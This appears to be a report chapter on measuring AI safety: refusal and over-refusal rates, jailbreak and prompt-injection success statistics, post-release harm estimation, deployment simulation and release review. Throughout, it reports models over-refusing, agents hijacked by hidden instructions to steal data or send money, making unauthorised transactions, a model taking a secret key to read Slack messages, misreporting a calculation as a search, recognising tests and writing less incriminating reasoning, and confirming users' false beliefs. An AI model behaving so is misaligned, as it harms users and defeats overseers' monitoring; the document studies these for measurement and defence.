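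Anthropic attributes most of the gap between the two models to requests about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. For example, it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. A law firm choosing a model might reasonably ignore the gap, but a pharmacy would have good reason to read the examples.

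Averages can also combine easy and hard tests. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1's harmless rate was 99.3 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for long conversations. The two tests use different cases and scoring rules, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. But if a company pooled the results, the combined rate would depend mostly on how many of each test it had run.

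Companies also differ in what they count. Anthropic counts a long conversation as a success only if every reply is appropriate, whereas OpenAI calculates the share of safe messages in simulated mental health conversations. If each of ten replies has an independent 2 per cent chance of being harmful, 98 per cent of replies are safe, but only about 82 per cent (0.98¹⁰) of conversations contain no harmful replies.

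An overall rate may conceal a language or group that the system serves badly, particularly if few test cases come from it. A company can subtract one group's failure rate from another's, but the margin for the difference is wider than for either rate alone:

1.96 × √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁)/*n*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)/*n*₂).

Suppose testers find 3 failures in 300 questions asked in a standard dialect and 9 in 300 asked in another. Speakers of the second dialect appear to get three times as many bad answers, but the gap is 2 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.2, so it might not exist. With 1,200 questions in each dialect and the same failure rates, the margin would be 1.1 points and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. A company should publish both groups' rates along with the gap, because it can close the gap by making answers worse for the group that gets better ones.

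### Needless refusals

A system that refuses everything has a perfect safe rate, so a safe rate means little without an over-refusal rate. Even a filter that seems accurate can turn away many more innocent users than harmful ones. Suppose the pharmacy chain gets 200,000 requests a week and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. It installs a filter that catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly stops 1 per cent of harmless ones:

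| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Harmless | 199,800 | 1,998 | 197,802 |

About 91 per cent of the blocks (1,998 of 2,188) stop harmless requests, because harmless requests are so much more common. A better catch rate would barely change this. To reduce wrong blocks to half of all blocks, the chain would need a filter that stopped fewer than 1 harmless request in 1,000. Whether 2,000 wrong blocks matter depends on how the chain responds to those customers. Sending them to a pharmacist takes some time, while a flat refusal may leave someone without advice they need.

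Anthropic reports harmless-response and over-refusal rates side by side, for the model alone and for its chat service, where standing instructions from the company accompany every conversation:

| Model | Harmless replies, model alone | Harmless replies, chat service | Over-refusal, model alone | Over-refusal, chat service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
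| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For all four models, the instructions made replies safer and needless refusals more common. They also changed the ranking. Without them, Fable 5.1 has the lowest harmless rate of the four, but in the chat service it is level with the best. The pharmacy chain would give the model the chain's own instructions, so neither column is a good forecast of its results, though the first suggests how much those instructions may need to improve the model's replies.

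The over-refusal figures come from requests that involve sensitive subjects but that the model should answer. They exclude blocks by Anthropic's production filters, which were off during these tests. Anthropic says its cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless work because it has chosen a wide safety margin, so a security engineer may be refused much more often than the table suggests. Anthropic counts cases where the model declined to engage as over-refusals, while OpenAI's assessment also covers excessive or judgemental caveats.

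Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more legitimate ones too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, on security tasks without production safeguards, the model helped with harmless and dual-use requests more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious ones least often. Anthropic found the reverse in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more. Developers can also change how readily a model refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. A reader would want to see the over-refusal rate before and after such a change.

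The trade-off is not fixed, however. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of failing on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails at least once in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 per cent. A model whose failure rate seems low for a single request may therefore offer little protection against someone who keeps trying.

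But the formula needs a separate failure rate for each harmful behaviour, and using an average can be badly misleading. Suppose a system fails on 10 per cent of attempts overall. If the rate is 10 per cent for every behaviour, 15 attempts at each will produce at least one failure for about 79 per cent of behaviours. If instead the system always fails on a tenth of the behaviours and never on the rest, the figure stays at 10 per cent however many attempts are made. Engineers repairing the second system can look for what those few behaviours have in common, whereas the first system is weak across all behaviours.

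OpenAI published a result of this kind for Astra, using attacks from Gray Swan, an AI testing company that runs public competitions in which people try to divert AI agents by prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, describe one of these competitions. The benchmark for Astra has 1,810 selected attacks from early 2026, in which hidden instructions try to make an agent steal data, destroy files or send money. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

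If every behaviour were equally vulnerable, those figures would correspond to about 0.6 per cent per attempt for Astra and 2.1 per cent for Sol. After 100 attempts, the rates would then rise to roughly 45 and 88 per cent. If the weakness lay entirely in a few behaviours that always failed, the rates would be 8.5 and 27.0 per cent after a single attempt and would stay there after 100. The actual rates after 100 attempts are probably somewhere between these estimates. OpenAI's chart also includes results for one and ten attempts, which help to show how fast the risk grows.

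Astra clearly resisted these attacks better than the other model. But the attackers competed months before its release, so they probably had no chance to adapt to it. The choice of attacker can also matter as much as the choice of model. When OpenAI set its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against the older GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red teamers.

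OpenAI produced the 99.79 per cent figure for Astra with GPT-Red, which it also uses to train its models. The Gray Swan result is therefore more independent evidence, though less favourable.

### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one jailbreak is more powerful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the rates do not support many of these claims. They say a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Comparing a new medical treatment's two-year survival rate with an old treatment's three-year rate, for example, would not show which is better, however large the trial. The second condition is that each rate is a valid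 measurement of its quantity.

The researchers, all at Microsoft, found a close equivalent in a 2023 paper on jailbreaking, which reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for an established method, GCG. But GCG got one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight at each of 49 settings, and a request counted as a success if the most promising reply was harmful. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time.

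Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well simply repeating a request works. They took 160 requests from another study, which had compared 17 jailbreaks, and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. The model complied at least once for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88 per cent, with about 50 attempts. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but a jailbreak needs to beat simple repetition before its success can be attributed to its design.

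The second condition can fail when the requests aren't clearly harmful. The researchers considered ten supposedly harmful requests about politics in the same collection. They thought complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Other requests labeled harmful included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model that answers these questions gets a worse score without doing anything dangerous.

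A comparison of two systems can also be wrong because of the judge, even if the same judge scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each truly fail on half the attacks, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time about both. If the judge catches 76 per cent of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its safe ones, the measured failure rate is 46 per cent. If it catches 90 per cent of the second system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its safe ones, the measured rate is 60 per cent. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though the systems are equally safe. Correcting for the judge's errors, as the pharmacy chain did, fixes this only if the company estimates those errors separately for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues find that researchers rarely do this in jailbreaking studies.

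A model's failure rate also depends on how testers chose the attacks. OpenAI built one set of jailbreaks by having automated attackers find ways past its earlier models. Those models therefore score badly on it, as the company acknowledges, and a new model such as Astra might do better partly because nobody selected the attacks to defeat it. OpenAI took half the attacks from an attacker that it had kept out of Astra's training. This is a good check on whether Astra had only learned to resist the attackers used in its training, but it does not remove Astra's advantage over the older models.

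### Saturated tests and new scoring rules

A test becomes saturated when most new models get nearly full marks, so it can no longer distinguish between them or show improvement. *GPT 5.5*, an earlier review by thezvi, argues that one OpenAI model's score of 99.8 per cent was too high for the test to be realistic. Developers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks after its standard safety tests became relatively saturated, and it has retired two prompt injection tests for the same reason. Anthropic added harder sets of both harmful and harmless requests in its card for Claude Opus 4.6.

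Harder tests show differences between models again, but their results can't be compared directly with older ones. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, and it states that the benchmarks' error rates do not represent ordinary use. To get an estimate closer to ordinary use, OpenAI has replayed samples of real conversations with a new model. As with the jailbreaks, a test built from past failures also favours new models, because some of an older model's failures will have been due to chance, and a new model won't repeat all of them even if it is no safer overall.

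Changing the categories can move a total just as much. In 2025, Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 98.76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Fable 5.1's later rate of 94.67 per cent isn't directly comparable, because the test has changed. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the later Claude Mythos Preview card, lists a new category for illegal and controlled substances, and others that Anthropic had split or merged. Illegal substances are the subject on which Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both did worse than Opus 5. The totals don't show how Opus 4.1 would have done on those requests.

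Sometimes a company changes how it scores responses while keeping the requests similar. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test of covert influence campaigns with a new one made up of 16 scenarios, each producing ten conversations. The new rules count partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful, even if the model stops before finishing, so a model that behaved as before could get a lower score.

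In OpenAI's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, adjusting for answer length eliminated one model's lead over another. Longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something that earns points. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.6 before the adjustment, and both scored 57.0 after it. OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores almost three weeks after publishing them because it had set up the test incorrectly.

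The safest comparison is usually between models in the same edition of a card, if the company ran them all on the current test. Anthropic and OpenAI both include older models in this way and warn that the figures may differ from those they published before.

### Results with and without a safeguard

Safeguards can change a comparison even when the test stays the same. OpenAI put its models to work in simulated offices, with email, messaging, sales and project software. The tasks contained traps such as vague instructions and similar-looking files, though each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when an agent must stop and ask the user's permission. These are some of the rates at which things went wrong:

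| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Sol's overall rate is about five and a half times Astra's without the policy and less than three times Astra's with it. The comparison with the policy is closer to what users experience, because they get the policy by default. The comparison without it is a better guide to what might happen if a deployer left the policy out or an agent ignored it.

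The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but reduced Astra's only slightly. Astra's rate for misdirected data rose from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent. OpenAI's table has no margins of error, and such a small rise may well be due to chance. Still, the policy did not measurably reduce the failure that a company handling medical records would fear most, and the overall rate does not show this.

### Scores from different companies

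The problems that make two editions of one company's card hard to compare are worse between companies, so readers can't use these figures to rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic checks whether a reply helped with the harm the user requested, and its headline rate comes from single requests in seven languages. OpenAI checks whether a reply or action broke OpenAI's policies, and its headline rate comes from difficult past conversations. Google's 2025 cards for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro gave automated safety results as changes from an earlier Gemini model, so a reader could see whether the rate had risen or fallen but not the rate itself.

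An outside test can remove some of the differences. MLCommons's AILuminate gives every chatbot the same hidden requests across 12 kinds of hazard and uses the same automated evaluator to mark the replies. The December 2024 version gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires that fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies break the rules. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from openly available models. A system graded "Good" breaks the rules between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as the reference.

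That makes two companies' grades much easier to compare than their system cards, and keeping the requests hidden makes it harder to train a model for the test. But the grades are coarse and don't reflect needless refusals. The test also uses only single requests, and its evaluator may not be equally accurate for every system. The pharmacy chain could use the grades to rule out a weak model, but it would still need to run its own dose test on a model with a good grade.

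## Measuring harm after release

The invented pharmacy chain could not tell from a good result on its dose test how many customers receive unsafe advice, because that depends on what customers ask, and the chain chose the test questions itself. Developers have the same problem. OpenAI warns that its Production Benchmarks and several other tests in Astra's system card do not represent average traffic. One of the other tests uses only ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, so models make far more mistakes on it than in ordinary use.

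Even an improvement on a hard test may be larger or smaller in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results for an update to GPT-5 on both test conversations and real traffic:

| Subject | Failure rate on the test, before and after | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
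| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test was fairly accurate for suicide and self-harm but overestimated performance on the other two subjects. Both sets of figures also depend on OpenAI's definition of a good reply. Clinicians who judged replies on these subjects agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

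### Sources of evidence

Once a product is in use, a company can look for harm in several ways:

| Source | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | Known harms, across all the traffic the company may scan | Harms nobody has defined, and signs too indirect to recognise |
| Random audits | Any failure a reviewer can recognise, including those the classifiers pass | Rare harms, unless the sample is very large |
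| User reports | Failures that users notice and dislike | Failures that users don't notice, or that please them |
| Abuse investigations | Misuse coordinated across many accounts | One-off misuse, and schemes spread over several companies' products |
| Bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) | Flaws that a skilled person can reproduce | How often a flaw affects anyone, and harms that earn no payment |
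| Incident databases | Serious cases that reach the news or a volunteer | Private harms, and those nobody traces to AI |
| Surveys and trials | Effects on people's lives outside the chat | Rare injuries, and people who don't take part |

Anthropic has checked its own classifiers using Clio, a tool that lets staff study conversations without reading them, and published the results. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (*Clio*, 2024) tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew, and it assigned 94 per cent to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

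The researchers then compared how often the safety classifiers flagged each group with how worrying another model rated it. The two measures mostly agreed. But the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31 per cent of one group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes. The comparison treated the second model's ratings as correct, so some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in those ratings.

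Clio also helped Anthropic find misuse that would be invisible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. For safety investigations like this, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy protections, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

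User reports can be misleading as well as incomplete. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that relied on ratings might conclude that these conversations were going well.

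Counts of incidents depend heavily on who collects them. According to Rowe and colleagues, the OECD's monitor uses language models to gather incidents from the world's news and holds more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit reports, holds about 1,600. Neither total measures how much harm AI has caused. The databases are more useful to a company as a source of examples, because a problem with a competitor's product may also occur in its own.

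### Estimating prevalence

A company can estimate how common a harm is by combining a classifier with random audits. The pharmacy chain, for example, could use this method to estimate how often its assistant gives unsafe dose advice. The same method works for any harm in its register that a reviewer can recognise in a conversation.

The classifier scans a week's 200,000 conversations and flags 2,000. Pharmacists read a random 200 of those and find 40 harmful. At that rate, about 400 of the 2,000 flagged conversations are harmful. The classifier has probably missed some, so the pharmacists also read a random 2,000 of the 198,000 conversations it passed. They find one harmful conversation, which suggests about 99 in the whole unflagged group. The estimate for the week is therefore

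2,000 × 40/200 + 198,000 × 1/2,000 = 400 + 99 = 499,

or about 0.25 per cent of all conversations. If the chain had simply reported the share that the classifier flagged, its figure would have been 1 per cent, four times too high.

The number of harmful conversations among the 198,000 unflagged ones is very uncertain because the pharmacists found only one. If only 3 were harmful, the pharmacists would have had about a 3 per cent chance of finding any. If 550 were harmful, they would have had about a 3 per cent chance of finding no more than one. Their result is therefore compatible with a total of roughly 3 to 550. The estimate of 400 for the flagged group is much less uncertain, with a range of about 290 to 510. If that estimate is right, the classifier could be catching anywhere from 42 to 99 per cent of all harmful conversations.

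The chain would learn most from reading more unflagged conversations. If the pharmacists read 20,000 and found ten harmful ones, the estimate would still be 99, but the range would narrow to about 47 to 182. The chain could read fewer by grouping the unflagged conversations by the classifier's score, sampling a much larger share of those just below the threshold for flagging than of the rest, and weighting each group by its size as before.

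A second pharmacist should also check every conversation labeled harmful in the unflagged group, because one mistaken label there adds 99 harmful conversations to the weekly estimate, compared with ten in the flagged group.

### What companies have estimated

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent for possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to a news report that Sharma and colleagues cite, so 0.15 per cent would be about 1.2 million people.

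The corresponding shares of messages were lower, at 0.05 per cent for suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03 per cent for attachment and 0.01 per cent for psychosis or mania. Someone in crisis may also ask for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, and those messages bring the share down. Comparisons between companies therefore depend on whether each company counts users, conversations or messages.

These figures describe users' apparent state of mind but do not show that ChatGPT caused it or responded badly. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80 per cent less common. It did not say how common they still were, so outsiders cannot calculate how many vulnerable people received such a reply.

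OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that might change materially, and gave no margins of error. Because the signs are so rare, small differences in method can change the estimates a great deal. OpenAI has to accept some false alarms for its system to find a useful share of real cases, and the system probably misses other real cases. In a later article on recognising context, OpenAI acknowledged that signs of risk may be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in an ordinary conversation.

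Sharma and colleagues tried to measure harm more directly by studying 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. They looked for false beliefs about reality, moral judgements that users handed over to Claude, and important personal actions that users let it direct. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers distinguished conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions from those in which the user seemed to have acted on a false belief or to regret following Claude's advice.

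Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In a typical example, Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude, then told Claude that the words did not sound like their own.

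Rates differed widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. A company whose product mainly gives personal advice is likely to see a higher rate than Claude's average.

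The researchers consider their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound, because many people never return to the chat to describe what happened. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it and expressed no regret. But false alarms could make the rates too high. The larger model's grades fell within one level of a person's in over 95 per cent of cases, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can mean confusing "moderate" with "severe". The 95 per cent range for the rate of distorted beliefs, 0.045 to 0.052 per cent, accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Wrongly counting 1 conversation in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. The descriptions of what goes wrong are therefore stronger evidence than the exact rates.

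### Studying people instead of conversations

To find out whether a chatbot changes people's lives, researchers have to follow its users over time. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with others and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

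A trial like this can detect that a person has become lonelier even if they never mention it to ChatGPT. Random assignment also lets researchers attribute a difference between text and voice users to the product, but it supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. Those who used it more tended to have worse outcomes, which could mean that heavy use made them lonelier or that lonely people used it more.

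Trials are also too small to study rare harms. If 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial of 1,000 people would include, on average, fewer than one such person. Companies can find these cases in usage data but can rarely see what happened to the people afterwards, so they need both trials and usage data.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Usage data normally arrives after people have met the failures. OpenAI now tries to predict prevalence before release, using a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

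1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing details that identify users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of failure, and use a model judge to count the known kinds.
5. After release, count the same failures in real traffic and compare them with the prediction.

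OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test of simulated deployment on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, covering several GPT-5 models and 20 kinds of failure. In 84 per cent of cases where the rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. For the kinds of failure that OpenAI's hard test sets also cover, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the hard tests 54 per cent, little better than chance. The typical error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7.

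The method compared less well with a very simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the baseline in only 11 of 20 categories, and no better on average. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8. A company most needs to know about these large changes, but it cannot tell in advance which categories they will affect.

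The simulation underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. Changes in what people ask caused smaller errors in these tests, but might matter more if a new model could do something its predecessor could not.

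OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so red teaming and tests of specific dangers are still necessary.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions can have real effects. For example, an untested model with access to live systems could delete real files during the test. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original files. In one experiment, a judge tried to tell simulated work from the real record. When the simulating model had little information, the judge mistook the simulation for the real record only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulating model had the original record, the files, past tool responses and read-only access to other services, this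 rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53 per cent fewer than Sol's 73. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

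Although Astra's total was lower, the monitor flagged it more often for searching for passwords and keys. The monitor relied on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the apparent improvement might therefore come from misbehaviour that was harder to detect. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about risks inside the company, not as a direct measure of how safe Astra is for customers.

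The pharmacy chain could use the same method on a smaller scale. If its developer offers a new version of the model, the chain can replay a few thousand stored questions about doses and have pharmacists compare the new replies with the old ones. Outsiders without such records can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but in 64 per cent of cases the method still correctly identified which of two models would do better.

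### Models that recognise tests

Another advantage of replay is that models may be less likely to recognise real requests as a test. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and may behave better or worse because of it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that a test result may then no longer indicate how they behave in real use. Test questions often look like exam papers or combine temptations that are unlikely to occur together, while real requests are messier.

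Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled as tests nearly 100 per cent of conventional test records and about 5 per cent each of real and replayed conversations. This shows that the model can distinguish conventional tests from real use when asked, but does not prove that it was making that distinction while working.

Replay is only a partial solution, particularly for agents, because models can still suspect that they are being tested. Astra's written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6 per cent of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original records. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed it, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer level 3 flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an outside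 group that tests models for deception, found test awareness in about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's behaviour.

A company therefore still has to check real use after release, even if its simulation was realistic.

### What companies cannot see

No company can examine all use of its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published study of Claude. Anthropic has agreed not to retain some organisations' data, and it excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with such agreements, even from safety investigations. Companies that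 handle medical or financial records have good reason to want these terms, so a developer may know least about some of the most sensitive uses. If the pharmacy chain has such an agreement, only the chain can estimate how often its assistant fails.

Developers have even less information about how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Developers receive no record of these conversations, and users can remove the safeguards. To learn about harms, developers have to rely on incident reports, outside research and whatever users choose to share.

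Privacy protections can also hide harms. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, because a summary of a small group might identify someone. It is therefore unsuitable for finding a single extreme case. Its protections also have no mathematical guarantee. The developers tested them and found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper by outside researchers, examines how someone might extract private information from Clio's summaries.

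Many victims of AI-related harm never use the system involved. Someone who loses money to an AI-written scam may not know that AI was involved, and the scammer's request to the AI for a polite payment reminder may look harmless. Customer complaints will not reveal such harms, but police reports, news stories and social media posts sometimes do.

Even when a company finds a harmful conversation, it usually does not know whether anyone was hurt. The pharmacy chain estimated 499 conversations a week with unsafe dose advice. The number of people injured is

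harmful conversations × share who follow the advice × share of those who are injured.

If 1 customer in 10 follows the advice and 1 in 50 of those falls ill, the advice injures about one person a week. If the shares are 1 in 3 and 1 in 20, it injures about eight. The chat records contain neither share. The chain could ask its pharmacists to contact affected customers, which would also let them correct the advice, and could compare the findings with reports of bad reactions. Some customers will not answer, and an illness may have another cause.

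### Revising the list of harms

Companies should use what they learn from real use to decide what to look for next. After its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card describes new test sets for both, built around cases that its existing models had handled poorly. OpenAI has also said that its safeguards are weaker in long conversations, and it created a set of difficult long conversations to test those safeguards.

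Suppose that in the one harmful conversation the pharmacists found among the unflagged ones, a customer gave a child's weight in stones and the assistant read it as kilograms. The classifier did not flag the conversation because the dose would have been correct for the weight the assistant used. The chain adds unit confusion to its register as a cause of unsafe doses, writes test cases for it, and searches past conversations for similar mistakes. It also tells the developer, since products built by the developer's other customers may have the same fault.

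Each revision makes the next prevalence figure harder to compare with the last. If the classifier starts detecting mistakes about units, the measured rate may rise even though the assistant has not changed. Where customers' privacy rights allow, the chain can avoid a false alarm by keeping a sample of old conversations and scoring them again under the new definition.

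## Deciding whether the results permit release

After testing a product, large developers use two systems to decide whether to release it. In an ordinary release review, staff check whether the product's likely harms are under control. A frontier safety policy covers a few severe dangers.

### Ordinary release review

From July 2025 to June 2026, product teams at Microsoft submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. Software sorts each one by the team's answers to the factual questions described earlier. Microsoft has added quality checks to this sorting, which matter because a wrong answer could leave a team with too few requirements.

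More than 450 cases went to the Sensitive Uses team for closer review. The team's criteria cover injury and effects on people's legal status, access to healthcare, other opportunities in life and human rights. Cameras, for example, might restrict human rights by discouraging people from gathering in public. Over 30 per cent of the cases involved agents or similar systems, and nearly 30 per cent involved systems built for particular customers. About a fifth of these custom systems were for healthcare and life sciences.

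Reviewers can also approve a product for a limited group. Microsoft first released Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States because the team had done its user research with people like them. It also gave its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to a few customers before opening a public preview in August 2026.

Microsoft's totals count reviews and don't show how many products the reviewers delayed, changed or stopped. A company that rejected one product in ten could publish the same figures as one that approved everything.

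### Testing an image generator

Microsoft gives a fuller account of one product, MAI-Image-1, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. The developers were most concerned about explicit violence, nudity and the safety of children. They filtered violent and sexually exploitative material out of the training data, then tested the model in five steps:

1. They tried the bare model with no filters. It produced some harmful pictures, especially in response to jailbreaks.
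2. They switched on filters that screen both requests and finished pictures. Microsoft calls the results strong, with some difficult cases left over.
3. They ran an internal set of adversarial requests with the filters on. A few pictures needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors.
4. They tested the improved filters on a public benchmark. The filters blocked more pictures, and Microsoft judged the remaining cases highly ambiguous.
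5. They looked at child safety separately. The model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for instance in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter more sensitive.

This order makes sense. Testing the bare model shows how much the product depends on its filters. An outside benchmark helps check whether the new detectors work on requests other than the ones that led the team to add them.

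The last step is the clearest example of a decision about release. The team accepted that a more sensitive filter would block some harmless pictures, because the harm to children could be so serious. They could not have made that choice if a single limit on false alarms had applied to every kind of harm.

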